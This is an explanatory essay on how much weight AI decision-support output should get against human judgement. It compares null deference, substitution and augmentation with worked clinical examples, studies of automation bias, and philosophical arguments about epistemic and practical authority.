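# AI advice and human authority: deference, replacement and augmentation

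## Who decides when an AI system advises: the three models

Hospitals, courts, banks and employers use decision-support systems, which are computer programs that estimate things a person then has to act on, such as the chance that a patient has a disease or that a borrower will default. Older systems apply rules that human experts wrote. Most newer ones find patterns in large numbers of past cases, and their users often cannot reconstruct how they produced a particular output. In all these settings, someone already holds a decision right, a recognised entitlement to make the decision and have it take effect, regardless of who knows most. Once an AI system advises that person, someone must settle how much its output should count and who has the last word when the two disagree.

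The three broad models differ in how much authority they give the AI system's output. Under null deference, the human gives it no authority. Under substitution, the output replaces human judgement. Augmentation with refusal lies between these two. The output counts as a reason, but a human keeps the final say and a usable power to reject it.

Suppose a doctor examines a patient and puts the chance of a disease at 30%, while an AI system puts it at 70%. Because treatment carries risks, the clinic starts it only when the chance is above 50%. Under null deference, the doctor stays at 30% and does not treat. Under substitution, the doctor adopts the AI's 70% and treats. Under augmentation, the doctor moves part of the way toward 70% and treats only if the new estimate is above 50%.

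| Model | Weight on the AI's estimate | Final estimate | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null deference | 0 | 30% | No |
| Augmentation with refusal | 0.4 | 46% | No |
| Augmentation with refusal | 0.6 | 54% | Yes |
| Substitution | 1 | 70% | Yes |

The two doctors who follow the augmentation model see the same numbers and have the same power to refuse the AI's advice, but only one of them treats the patient.

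### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists have a standard measure for how far a person moves. In a judge–advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) makes a numerical estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. For the doctor who ends at 46%, the value is (46 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.4.

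The same formula gives the smallest weight that can change the decision. Put the treatment threshold in place of the final estimate, and the result is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. Had the doctor started at 45%, any weight above 0.2 would have led to treatment; had she started at 10%, it would have taken more than two thirds. So a hospital that told its doctors to "give the AI moderate weight" would be giving an instruction whose effect varied from patient to patient. (A weighted average is also only one way to combine two probabilities, and not always the best one.)

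*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Applied to the doctor, these weights give 42.8%, 44.8% and 49.2%, all below the threshold. Many of the tasks were things like guessing the distance between two cities, so the figures are a poor guide to any particular clinic, but they suggest ordinary caution towards a well-regarded advisor can be enough to leave a decision unchanged. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports similar average weights in a forecasting experiment, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* puts the rational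 weight at about 0.5 when judge and advisor are equally accurate. A weight of 0.5 would leave this doctor exactly at the threshold.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mean weight of advice of 0.3 can come from a person who never averages, but keeps the first estimate 70% of the time and adopts the advice outright the other 30%. Across a hundred patients like the one above, a doctor who always moves three tenths of the way towards the advice ends at 42% each time and treats nobody, while a doctor who switches between ignoring and adopting the advice treats thirty, with the same average weight.

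Many systems give only a verdict, such as "disease" or "no disease", so there is no distance to measure. Researchers instead count how often people change an initial answer to match the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this measure as the "switch fraction".

### Belief and the right to decide

Discussions of AI advice often confuse the question of how likely the disease is with the question of who may order the treatment. The first is about knowledge. An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you on some question that its view should carry special weight in what you believe. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems could qualify because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users in a narrow field, though he thinks few current systems meet the full requirements. The second question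 is about who is entitled to decide, and accuracy does not give a source that entitlement. Even if the doctor fully accepts the 70% estimate, the patient, whose consent is required, may still decline the treatment. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that build things on a user's behalf, similarly notes that a model may have no right to make a decision even when it is certain about it.

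Conversely, employers may require staff to follow a system that the staff distrust, as Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. They describe an AI that recommends how to share out work. In one arrangement, employees can question its recommendations and a manager decides. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and anyone who departs from them has to justify it. The second arrangement gives the AI far more influence over who does what, even though the software is identical and nobody need have changed their mind about its accuracy.

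It follows that a list of who holds which rights cannot show which of the three models is in operation. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) holds that the allocation of decision rights determines whether AI augments human judgement or replaces it. That is too quick. A reviewer may have full power to refuse and still approve every recommendation, and this is substitution in practice, whatever the job description says. (To be fair, the same work goes on to ask whether workers have "real" authority, which is closer to the point.)

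The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate proposes projects and a superior can always overrule him. Each spends effort on finding out which projects are good. With probability E, the superior succeeds and picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she learns nothing, and if the subordinate has learned something, she approves his proposal, because choosing blind could leave her with a worse project. In those cases he has real authority and she has only formal authority. Approving his proposals without knowing their merits is sensible, at least as long as their interests overlap. She does so more often when she is overloaded or a decision is urgent, because she has less time to find out for herself.

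The model mostly applies to AI advice. If a radiologist has time to read one scan in five independently, E is 0.2, and the system's recommendation settles the other 80% of cases even though she signs all of them. The subordinate's self-interest does not carry over, and its nearest equivalent is a gap between what the developers trained the system to predict and what the patient needs. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can also acquire real authority while managers retain formal sign-off, according to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026).

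### Null deference

"Null deference" is a label for a position that several authors hold but that has no established name. They hold that the fact that an AI produced an answer is no reason to agree with it. Under strict null deference, the output plays no part in the decision, because a rule excludes it or the decision-maker never sees it. Under mild null deference, the decision-maker may use the output to find evidence, provided that she can check the evidence herself and gives weight only to that evidence.

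Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify on receiving it, from soft information, which she cannot verify and which therefore amounts to a bare suggestion. The distinction fits mild null deference well, since the human accepts the hard part of an AI's output and discards the soft part. Suppose the system marks a shadow on the scan. The doctor looks, sees a shadow that she had missed, and raises her own estimate to 55%. She now treats the patient, and the system's 70% plays no part in her decision. If she looks and finds nothing unusual, she goes back to 30%, whereas an augmenting doctor would still be influenced somewhat by the disagreement.

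This complicates the measurement. The doctor who went from 30% to 55% because of the shadow gave the AI's opinion no weight, yet her weight of advice is 25/40, or 0.625, which is higher than that of the augmenting doctor who ended at 54%. The formula measures only how far an estimate moved, whatever the reason. The mild form also requires something the doctor can check. If a system returns only a risk score computed from hundreds of variables, she has nothing to check, and the mild form becomes the same as the strict one.

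One argument for null deference depends on what counts as an authority. On belief-based accounts, which Lange illustrates with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgements. Anyone who accepts this and doubts that AI systems have beliefs will deny that they are authorities. Lange instead concludes that the belief-based account must be wrong, because AI systems already seem to fill the role of authorities. Even if the account is right, it does not justify null deference by itself. A thermometer has no beliefs, but a reading of 39 degrees is still a good reason to think that the patient has a fever. Someone who wants to give an AI's estimate no weight must also explain why it differs from an instrument reading.

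### Substitution and automation bias

Substitution can happen by rule, as when the system's output triggers the treatment order without any human step. It can also happen by habit, when a reviewer has the power to reject the system's output but never does. In matters of belief, philosophers call the corresponding attitude preemption, meaning that an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons instead of adding to them.

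Substitution by habit is hard to spot from the outside. A clinic can easily count overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation. But a reviewer with no overrides may have examined every case and found nothing to object to, or may not have looked. The clinic can tell which only from cases where the AI was wrong and the reviewer had the means to notice.

Those are also the cases that define automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so against the evidence of their instruments. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Acting on a false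 cue like this is an error of commission. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system raised no alarm, although other signs showed a problem.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. Suppose the AI's 70% rests on a scan from a different patient, whose name is on the image. A doctor who treats without checking the name has the weak form, which looks much like negligence. If she reads the name, sees the mismatch and treats anyway because the system is usually right, she has the strong form, in which she gives the output more credit than her own judgement only because of where it came from.

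Following an AI against one's first opinion is not always automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own view for a conflicting AI recommendation. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of the total, they gave up a correct evaluation for bad advice, and only these cases count as automation bias. The experimenters could sort the cases because they knew the right answers, which the pathologists did not know when they were deciding.

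### Augmentation and the human in the loop

Institutions that want to keep a person in charge usually promise a "human in the loop", meaning that somebody must act, typically by approving, before an output takes effect. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The phrase doesn't specify how much weight the person gives the output or whether she could refuse it, so it applies both when AI augments her judgment and when she habitually lets it replace her judgment.

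Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the phrase "too thin" for this reason. They argue that humans keep their authority only if the system is designed so that its outputs remain advisory and staff can contest them, interrupt them, and reject them without breaking the workflow. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies a similar requirement to medicine, where a physician who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it, and the changed diagnosis must take effect. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that the person who approves must be able to inspect the evidence and ask for further checks. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may bear responsibility for results she could not control.

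Professional risk can also deter people from rejecting an AI system's advice, even when doing so is technically simple. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not regard risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, as particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Physicians who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that monitors prescriptions for controlled drugs, risk being known as "overprescribers" and, in the worst case, losing their licence. Training these people to trust the software less would change little, because they follow it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

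Human reviewers also need enough time to check a system's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts using Lavender, a system that listed potential targets during the Gaza war, sometimes spent only a few seconds on each one before approving it. The analysts had the formal power to reject targets. But insofar as they had no reasonable chance to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues describe the resulting errors as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

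## The argument for following the more reliable source

Checking an AI system's output improves decisions only if the person checking it removes more mistakes than she adds. If the system is right much more often than she is, she may do best to follow it every time. This is the strongest case for substitution. Philosophers developed most of it in thinking about governments and human experts.

### Authority over action

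The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. Under his answer, the normal justification thesis, someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by treating her directives as binding than by deciding for yourself. For example, if a tourist wants to get down a mountain alive and his guide judges snow conditions better than he does, he serves his own aim by turning back when she tells him to, even if the slope looks safe to him.

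According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz thinks that a binding directive provides both a reason to act and a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons. This makes "binding" mean more than "very weighty". The exclusion can be narrow. When a manager tells an employee how to arrange a warehouse, the employee should set aside his view that another layout would be more efficient, but he can still refuse if the manager's layout is dangerous.

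Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, identifies two further conditions in Raz's account. Under the dependence condition, the authority must base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person who follows them. The independence condition exempts matters from the thesis when deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, so a matchmaking program with an excellent record would have no authority over whom anyone marries. Kirby also asks whether Raz needs a fourth condition, that the person reliably believes the other three are met. Without it, a superb but untested AI system would have authority over doctors who had no reason to trust it.

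Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that even if you would act better on your own reasons by following someone's directives, that is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you. You may be foolish to ignore a brilliant investment adviser, but that doesn't entitle her to order you to sell your shares. If Darwall is right, Raz's thesis can show when a doctor would be wise to follow an AI system, but not whether anyone may require her to.

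### From action to belief

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea to belief in 2012. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, quotes her condition for preemption: an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons". She supports it mainly with the track-record argument. If someone gets more questions of a certain kind right than you do, you will get more of them right by adopting her answers than by reasoning for yourself, and combining her answers with your own reasoning only brings back some of your mistakes. In Popowicz's example, an authority is 78% confident of a claim that I am inclined to doubt. If I mix in my doubts, I end up below 78%, further from the estimate of the person more likely to be right.

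Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and a doctor 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, they agree on 740 (720 rightly and 20 wrongly). Of the 260 on whom they disagree, the system is right about 180 and the doctor about 80. If the doctor always follows the system, she gets 900 patients right. If she can't tell when she is likely to be right, and follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 850 right.

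However, the argument establishes less than Zagzebski needs. It shows that the system alone does better than the doctor alone, and that carelessly combining their judgments does worse than relying on the system. Combining them carefully might still do better than either alone. Similarly, combining the readings of two thermometers can be more accurate than using the better one alone, provided that their errors are independent and you give the better one more weight.

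Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, offer a different defence, which closes part of this gap. They argue that when you learn what an authority believes, you typically also get a reason to think that she has evaluated your own evidence better than you did, so using that evidence again would count it twice.

In the earlier clinic example, the AI system puts the chance of disease at 70%, and the clinic treats above 50%. Suppose the doctor also has a normal blood test, a result three times as common among patients without the disease as among patients with it. If the system's 70% already takes the test into account, she should keep that figure and treat. If it doesn't, and the test is independent of whatever the system did use, the odds of disease fall from 7:3 to 7:9, or a chance of about 44%, and she should not treat. Preemption therefore gives the right answer here only if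 the system had the blood test.

### AI systems as authorities

Lange takes his definition of an authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A source is an authority for you in some field if you correctly believe that it can and will help you reach a goal such as true belief, because it is in a substantially better position than you in that field. Since the definition is relative to the user, a system that reads X-rays could be an authority for a newly qualified doctor but not for a specialist whose record is as good. Lange calls AI systems that meet the definition artificial epistemic authorities. He cites their reliability and their ability to detect patterns in large datasets that no person could find.

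The philosopher Rico Hauswald reached a similar conclusion by redefining "authority". He noticed that people also defer to sources that have no beliefs or do not testify. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald counts as an authority anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that you should adopt the attitude it suggests. Bell replies that this would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, which he thinks is absurd because it reduces authority to reliability. Others, including Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reject the idea from the start, arguing that language models can't be held accountable. But a source can deserve weight even if it isn't an authority, as the fever thermometer did.

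AI Preemptionism is Lange's name for the view that Zagzebski's condition also holds for recognised AI authorities. He grants that it looks even more attractive than the human version, since some systems give reproducible outputs, don't get tired and can improve faster than a human expert. He adds that they work without social or economic pressures, which is less convincing because the companies that build and sell them face those pressures. He still rejects the view because he thinks three objections to Zagzebski are stronger when applied to AI.

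An authority can miss something a non-expert knows, so people who defer uncritically may lose true beliefs they already had. A patient can often tell that her doctor has overlooked a symptom. Lange expects users of an opaque system with an outstanding record to assume that it has already considered everything they know. The evidence in the previous section gives this prediction little support. In a forecasting experiment, people gave slightly less weight to a personal AI assistant than to a human expert. Still, people might trust a system with a long record of beating specialists more than they trust an assistant.

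Preemption can also entrench people in a corrupt community, because those who have learned to defer to its leaders lose the means of finding out that the leaders are misguided. Human authorities sometimes reveal their unreliability by contradicting themselves or ignoring the standards of their field. Lange argues that AI outputs lack these signs of failure, and that AI systems that select what people read can hide contrary evidence from them. His argument applies more strongly to a chatbot or a news feed than to a system that reads scans, since biopsies will reveal many of that system's mistakes.

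The remaining objection is that someone who defers completely has to cut the link between her reasons and her belief. A human expert usually shares enough background with her that she can reconstruct some of his reasoning, whereas many AI systems give only a verdict, with no reasons to replace the ones she gave up. Popowicz reports that Zagzebski accepts this loss. If people can't have both, she would rather they had more true beliefs than beliefs that reflect all their own reasons. That seems sensible for a patient who only wants the right pill. A doctor loses more, because she has to explain the diagnosis and may later have to notice that a similar patient differs in some important way.

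### Weighing the verdict instead

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view. The AI's output becomes a contributory reason, meaning that the user adds it to her own reasons and does not discard them. He turns this into a rule under which she withholds or revisits her deference in four situations:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system, as when a clinic uses a tool tested on adults to diagnose a child.
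- Signs of unreliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A conflicting authority: a human expert or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- New evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In all other cases, she defers.

This comes very close to preemption. If none of the four situations arises, the doctor who started at 30% moves to 70% and treats, just as a preemptionist would. If the system's estimate were only one reason among others, her own 30% would still have some influence. Preemptionists could also accept most of the four situations as exceptions. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that laypeople should not use their own domain-specific reasons once an expert has given a judgement. Evidence that a tool has a poor record, or that nobody has tested it on children, is evidence about the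 source, so it seems to fall outside his ban. Only the new-evidence condition lets the doctor use her own medical findings, and Constantin and Grundmann's argument for preemption doesn't apply in that case, because a system can't have evaluated a blood test it never received.

The two views differ more in the work they require. A preemptionist doctor can skip her own examination, but under Lange's rule she has to examine the patient, or she would never discover that she knows something the system doesn't. Lange also expects this to slow the loss of skill. When two authorities conflict, the doctor must also choose between them. Bell suggests using the tests that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed for rival human experts, such as comparing their track records, looking for biases and checking whether other experts agree. Agreement among AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks if their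 developers trained them on the same data.

Users have new evidence more often in some fields than in others. Popowicz contrasts a layperson who asks the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with a patient who sees her doctor. The layperson has probably observed nothing relevant to quarks, but the patient experiences her symptoms directly, which the doctor does not. Preemption is therefore a much safer policy in physics than in medicine.

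Users also have to recognise that their evidence is new to the system, which can be hard. A doctor may know that a system reads only the scan. But if it draws on the hospital's entire electronic record, she may have no idea whether it received a blood test from another clinic. Her best estimate then lies between 44% and 70%, depending on how likely she thinks it is that the system lacked the test. It drops below the treatment threshold only if she is more than 76% sure that the test was missing. Lange's condition is much less demanding, since it requires only that the omission be "plausible". That does no harm if she only looks again, and he suggests giving the system the missing fact and asking for an updated assessment. She can't do this where the software accepts only fixed inputs, and a doctor who rejects the 70% because of a merely plausible omission will often be wrong. A published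 list of the inputs behind each estimate would help her more than general advice to stay critical.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers often describe full deference with a reflection principle, under which, if you learn that an expert gives a claim a probability of 70%, you should too. Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and their co-authors have shown that the principle fails for modest experts, who aren't certain that theirs is the opinion to trust. Suppose Alice doesn't know whether Bob or Carol is the expert, and Bob is 80% sure that he is. If Alice supposes that Bob is the expert and copies all his opinions, she must be 80% sure that he is the expert. But she has just supposed that he is, so she must also be 100% sure.

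They replace reflection with a weaker principle, total trust, under which learning that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain value means your own should be too. They prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when, for any decision, you would rather have someone pursue your aims using the expert's probabilities than your present ones. This is equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

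On this result, handing over a decision (substitution) can be justified even when copying a belief (preemption) is not. Suppose an underconfident system gives a 90% chance of disease to every patient who has it and 20% to every patient who doesn't. A doctor who knows this can safely let the system decide, because the clinic's 50% threshold will sort the patients perfectly. But she would be wrong to adopt its numbers, since a reading of 90% should make her certain that the patient has the disease. Total trust, however, compares the expert's probabilities with the ones you had before you heard them. A doctor who sees the system's output and knows how to interpret it can expect to do at least as well as the system, so the argument for excluding her has to rest on her interpreting it badly or on the cost of her time.

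### Where substitution defeats its own purpose

The argument depends on getting more decisions right, and a system with the better overall record can still do worse than the doctor on some groups of cases. Suppose the 1,000 patients include 100 children. The system is right about 840 of the 900 adults but only 60 of the children, while the doctor is right about 80% of both groups. Always following the system gives 900 correct diagnoses, while following it for adults and the doctor for children gives 920. A hospital that accepts the track-record argument should therefore compare the two records within the narrowest groups for which it has enough cases.

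Track records also go out of date, and substitution can make this harder to notice. If a clinic treats every patient the system flags and most of them get better, nobody may be able to tell who had the disease and who would have recovered anyway. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a related tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. Lange's minimum requirements for deference include a way to keep checking reliability. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems can come close to meeting his requirements after rigorous clinical validation, if clinicians can also question anomalous results. The clinic needs evidence that doesn't come from the system, such as biopsies or a sample of cases that doctors diagnose without seeing its output.

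A system can also be accurate about the wrong thing. One that predicts which patients will return to the same hospital within a month may be a poor guide to who needs treatment now, because some very ill patients die at home or go to another hospital. Its outputs then fail Raz's dependence condition because they aren't based on the reasons the doctor should act on, and more accurate readmission predictions would not fix that.

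Raz's exception applies even when the system predicts the right thing. Popowicz mentions patients who must choose between a longer life and a shorter one of higher quality. An AI system might estimate both outcomes better than any doctor and still have no special insight into which a particular patient prefers. Even if the system learned to predict her choice, she might reasonably want to make it herself.

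## The argument for giving AI output no authority

The argument from track records assumes that being right more often is enough for a source's opinion to count. Several philosophers deny this. They think an AI system could outperform a doctor and still lack something it needs before its opinion should count, such as understanding, knowledge of causes or moral judgement. Most of them conclude only that AI is not an authority. Null deference requires the stronger claim that AI output deserves no weight.

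### Prediction without expertise

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors are obliged to defer to AI systems that outperform them at tasks such as diagnosis. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject this because they think an expert must understand her field as well as be accurate. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, summarise this requirement as the ability to recognise that something is true, appreciate why its truth matters and act on it. A system that outputs a figure such as "70%" does none of these things, so by this standard it is not an expert.

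Understanding helps most when a case is unusual. Suppose developers tested a system on 10,000 chest scans, none from a patient with a metal implant. A radiologist knows that metal can distort an image, so she discounts what she sees near an implant. The system may return a confident number despite the distortion. Its lack of understanding is therefore a good reason to distrust it on cases unlike those in the test. On cases similar to the tested ones, the test results already include any mistakes that the lack of understanding causes, so marking the system down again would count them twice.

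Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems lack understanding altogether. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues say that image-recognition systems appear to understand objects and scenes to some extent.

Ferrario and colleagues' position is closer to augmentation than to null deference. They argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. A patient would then defer to the radiologist working with her system, rather than to the system alone. *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, adds that Ferrario and colleagues allow AI systems "weak authority" in certain contexts.

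Mizrahi is harsher about language models, arguing that if they are "bullshit machines", their outputs deserve no special respect. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for the truth. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that plausible wording can make people feel they know something without the work of judging it. Both are good reasons not to treat fluent writing as evidence. But like the fever thermometer, a chatbot could still earn trust through testing. Nobody has done that testing for many of the open-ended questions people ask chatbots, so null deference is a sensible default for those questions.

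AI also differs from human experts in accountability. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that everyone depends on experts, and that this is acceptable because the understanding still exists in a person whom others can question, challenge and hold to account. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reports a widely held view that collaborative science needs trust as well as reliance, and that only accountable agents can be trusted. Reliance may be enough in a clinic. Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, studied what obstetricians and midwives thought of AI that reads fetal heart traces. The clinicians wanted to know the AI's limitations but did not expect it to be foolproof. If it was reliable, they would take it into account without treating it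 as an authority.

### Instruments and authorities

Boisseau (2026) criticizes the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

Lange notes that a source can be an authority without being an expert. On his definition, authority depends only on how a source compares with its user, whereas an expert must know more about a field than most people in the community. A second-year medical student may be an authority on blood pressure for her grandfather, though she isn't an expert. If authority works this way, showing that an AI system isn't an expert doesn't settle whether it is an authority for a particular user.

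Majszak and Sartori also regard AI as a new kind of case, in which something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. One reason the distinction blurs, according to Žliobaitė (2026) in *AI in Science*, is that an instrument that learns does some of the inference that scientists used to do. Duede, a philosopher of science, agrees that AI resembles both, but argues that neither the usual grounds for trusting instruments nor those for trusting experts can justify believing that deep learning is reliable.

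The distinction matters most when the doctor and the system disagree. She can test a suspect thermometer against another one and ask a colleague for his reasons. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, describes how two equally experienced physicians explain their reasoning to each other and may discover each other's blind spots. An algorithm can't adequately justify its reasoning, and the review finds it unclear how much weight the algorithm's suggestion then carries. It still carries some weight, because if a colleague with an excellent record left a diagnosis on a note and couldn't be reached to explain it, the doctor would have a reason to look at the case again.

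### Correlation and cause in medicine

Kerasidou and Kerasidou adopt Popowicz's idea that a doctor's authority comes from the practice she belongs to. Patients should listen to her because she knows how to use a method that is good at finding the truth. In Western medicine, that method involves forming hypotheses, testing them and looking for causes. Machine learning instead searches large datasets for correlations, often with no prior theory of how the variables are related. Its outputs don't come from the method that gives doctors their authority, so Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that medical AI should be one of the doctor's tools.

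Confusing correlation with causation can kill people. A hospital might keep deaths low among pneumonia patients with asthma by sending them straight to intensive care. A system trained on its records would correctly predict that these patients have a low risk of death. A doctor who kept them on an ordinary ward because of that prediction would be taking away the care that was saving them.

The philosopher Alex John London replies that doctors already do without causal explanations. For example, they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although it is unclear why it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine tries to close such gaps, partly through randomised controlled trials. They say that accepting something merely because it works may be practical, but isn't a reason to think we know the truth.

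However, a randomised trial of lithium can show that the drug makes patients better without showing how. Researchers can run the same kind of trial on an AI system by giving it to some doctors and not others, then comparing what happens to their patients. If the patients of doctors who have the system do better, the trial shows that using it causes better outcomes, even if nobody can explain its outputs. Some questions don't require knowing a cause. A doctor who wants to know whether a mole is cancerous can use a sign that reliably accompanies cancer without knowing what produces that sign.

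Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves mention that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, recently approved a skin-cancer detection system that can also work autonomously. If authority comes from medicine's methods, there is some case for giving it to a system that has passed medicine's own tests. The objection to giving AI output authority is much stronger for untested systems and for the use of predictions to choose treatments.

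### Moral advice

Nobody minds if you take a stranger's word about which train to catch, but many philosophers think that moral questions are different. Suppose a man asks a wise friend whether it would be wrong to hide a terminal diagnosis from his father. She says yes, and he believes her without seeing why. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, even if the friend is right, he lacks moral understanding, a grasp of the reasons that make an act right or wrong. He can't explain his choice to his father, and he will need to ask again when the next hard case comes along. He also tells his father the truth because his friend said so, when the better motive would be concern for what his father stands to lose.

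These complaints apply equally to an AI adviser. It is also hard to judge how good an AI system's moral judgement is. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but there is no comparable test for moral answers, and the man has at least watched his friend treat people well for years. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, adds an argument from Aristotle that emotions such as pity and shame are part of how people notice what matters morally, so a system without them might overlook things a decent person would see.

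Yang also discusses the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who worry that people who hand decisions about jobs and loans over to AI would lose practice in practical wisdom, which Aristotle considered part of living well, even if the AI decided more fairly than humans do. Yang replies that people won't defer on a damaging scale, because an AI system can't bear responsibility and humans must therefore stay involved. But responsibility may encourage deference at least as often as it prevents it. People who will take the blame for a decision have a motive to follow the tool, as the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers suggested.

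Refusing moral advice can also be a mistake. Someone whose poor judgement hurts another person can't excuse herself by saying that she did her own thinking. But disregarding a bare verdict usually does less harm in ethics than in medicine, because a chatbot can put moral reasons into words and its user can assess them. If the chatbot points out that the father may want to say goodbye to people, the man can see for himself that this matters. He is then practising mild null deference, and he loses little by it.

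The moral objection also doesn't apply to factual estimates. In the clinic, the system's 70% is a claim about disease, while the 50% threshold for treatment depends partly on how bad it is to treat a healthy person or leave an ill one untreated. A doctor could, without contradiction, accept the AI's advice about the disease and refuse its advice about the threshold.

### Verdicts that require deliberation

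A perfectly accurate opinion poll could not replace an election, because the point of an election is that the voters choose. Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, makes a similar claim about criminal verdicts. Judges tell jurors to convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt", but they usually explain the phrase briefly, so each jury has to work out what it means. An AI system can report how much uncertainty there is, but jurors must also decide whether their doubt is a reason to talk for longer or means that the evidence is too weak to convict.

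Jurors who convict know that they may be punishing an innocent person, and they accept responsibility for the punishment. Chakravarti cites the legal scholar James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christian jurors' fear of passing judgement, which they believed belonged to God. Whitman suggests that the rule of unanimity gave jurors some moral comfort, since twelve people shared the burden. In the 2026 film *Mercy*, an AI judge gives the defendant a "guilt score" of 97.5%. If Chakravarti is right, even an accurate score would not be a verdict, because nobody would have deliberated or accepted responsibility.

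An innocent defendant would probably care more about accuracy than about how hard the jurors struggled. If an AI system could halve the number of wrongful convictions, a court that refused to use it would be sending innocent people to prison to protect a procedure. Chakravarti's argument still allows courts to use AI, because it requires only that jurors deliberate, and they can deliberate about AI evidence much as they already do about an expert's estimate of the chance of a false DNA match. She allows that AI could help to find patterns in large amounts of evidence. A guilt score is harder to defend, because deciding guilt is the jurors' job. The argument therefore supports keeping certain outputs out of certain decisions. It has little bearing on diagnosis, because deliberation doesn't affect whether a patient has a tumour.

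### What null deference costs

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease. A doctor working alone finds 80 of them, and an AI system finds 90. Each also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Under strict null deference, the doctor ignores the system completely, so the clinic misses ten more ill patients than it would by always following the system, with no fewer false alarms.

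Mild null deference can do much better. If the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently, the system will flag 18 of the 20 ill patients she missed. She looks at their scans again and changes her mind only when she finds evidence herself. Assume, generously, that a second look never leads her to flag a healthy patient.

| Policy | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|
| Strict null deference | 20 |
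| Mild null deference, evidence visible in none of the 18 | 20 |
| Mild null deference, evidence visible in half | 11 |
| Mild null deference, evidence visible in two thirds | 8 |
| Always following the system | 10 |

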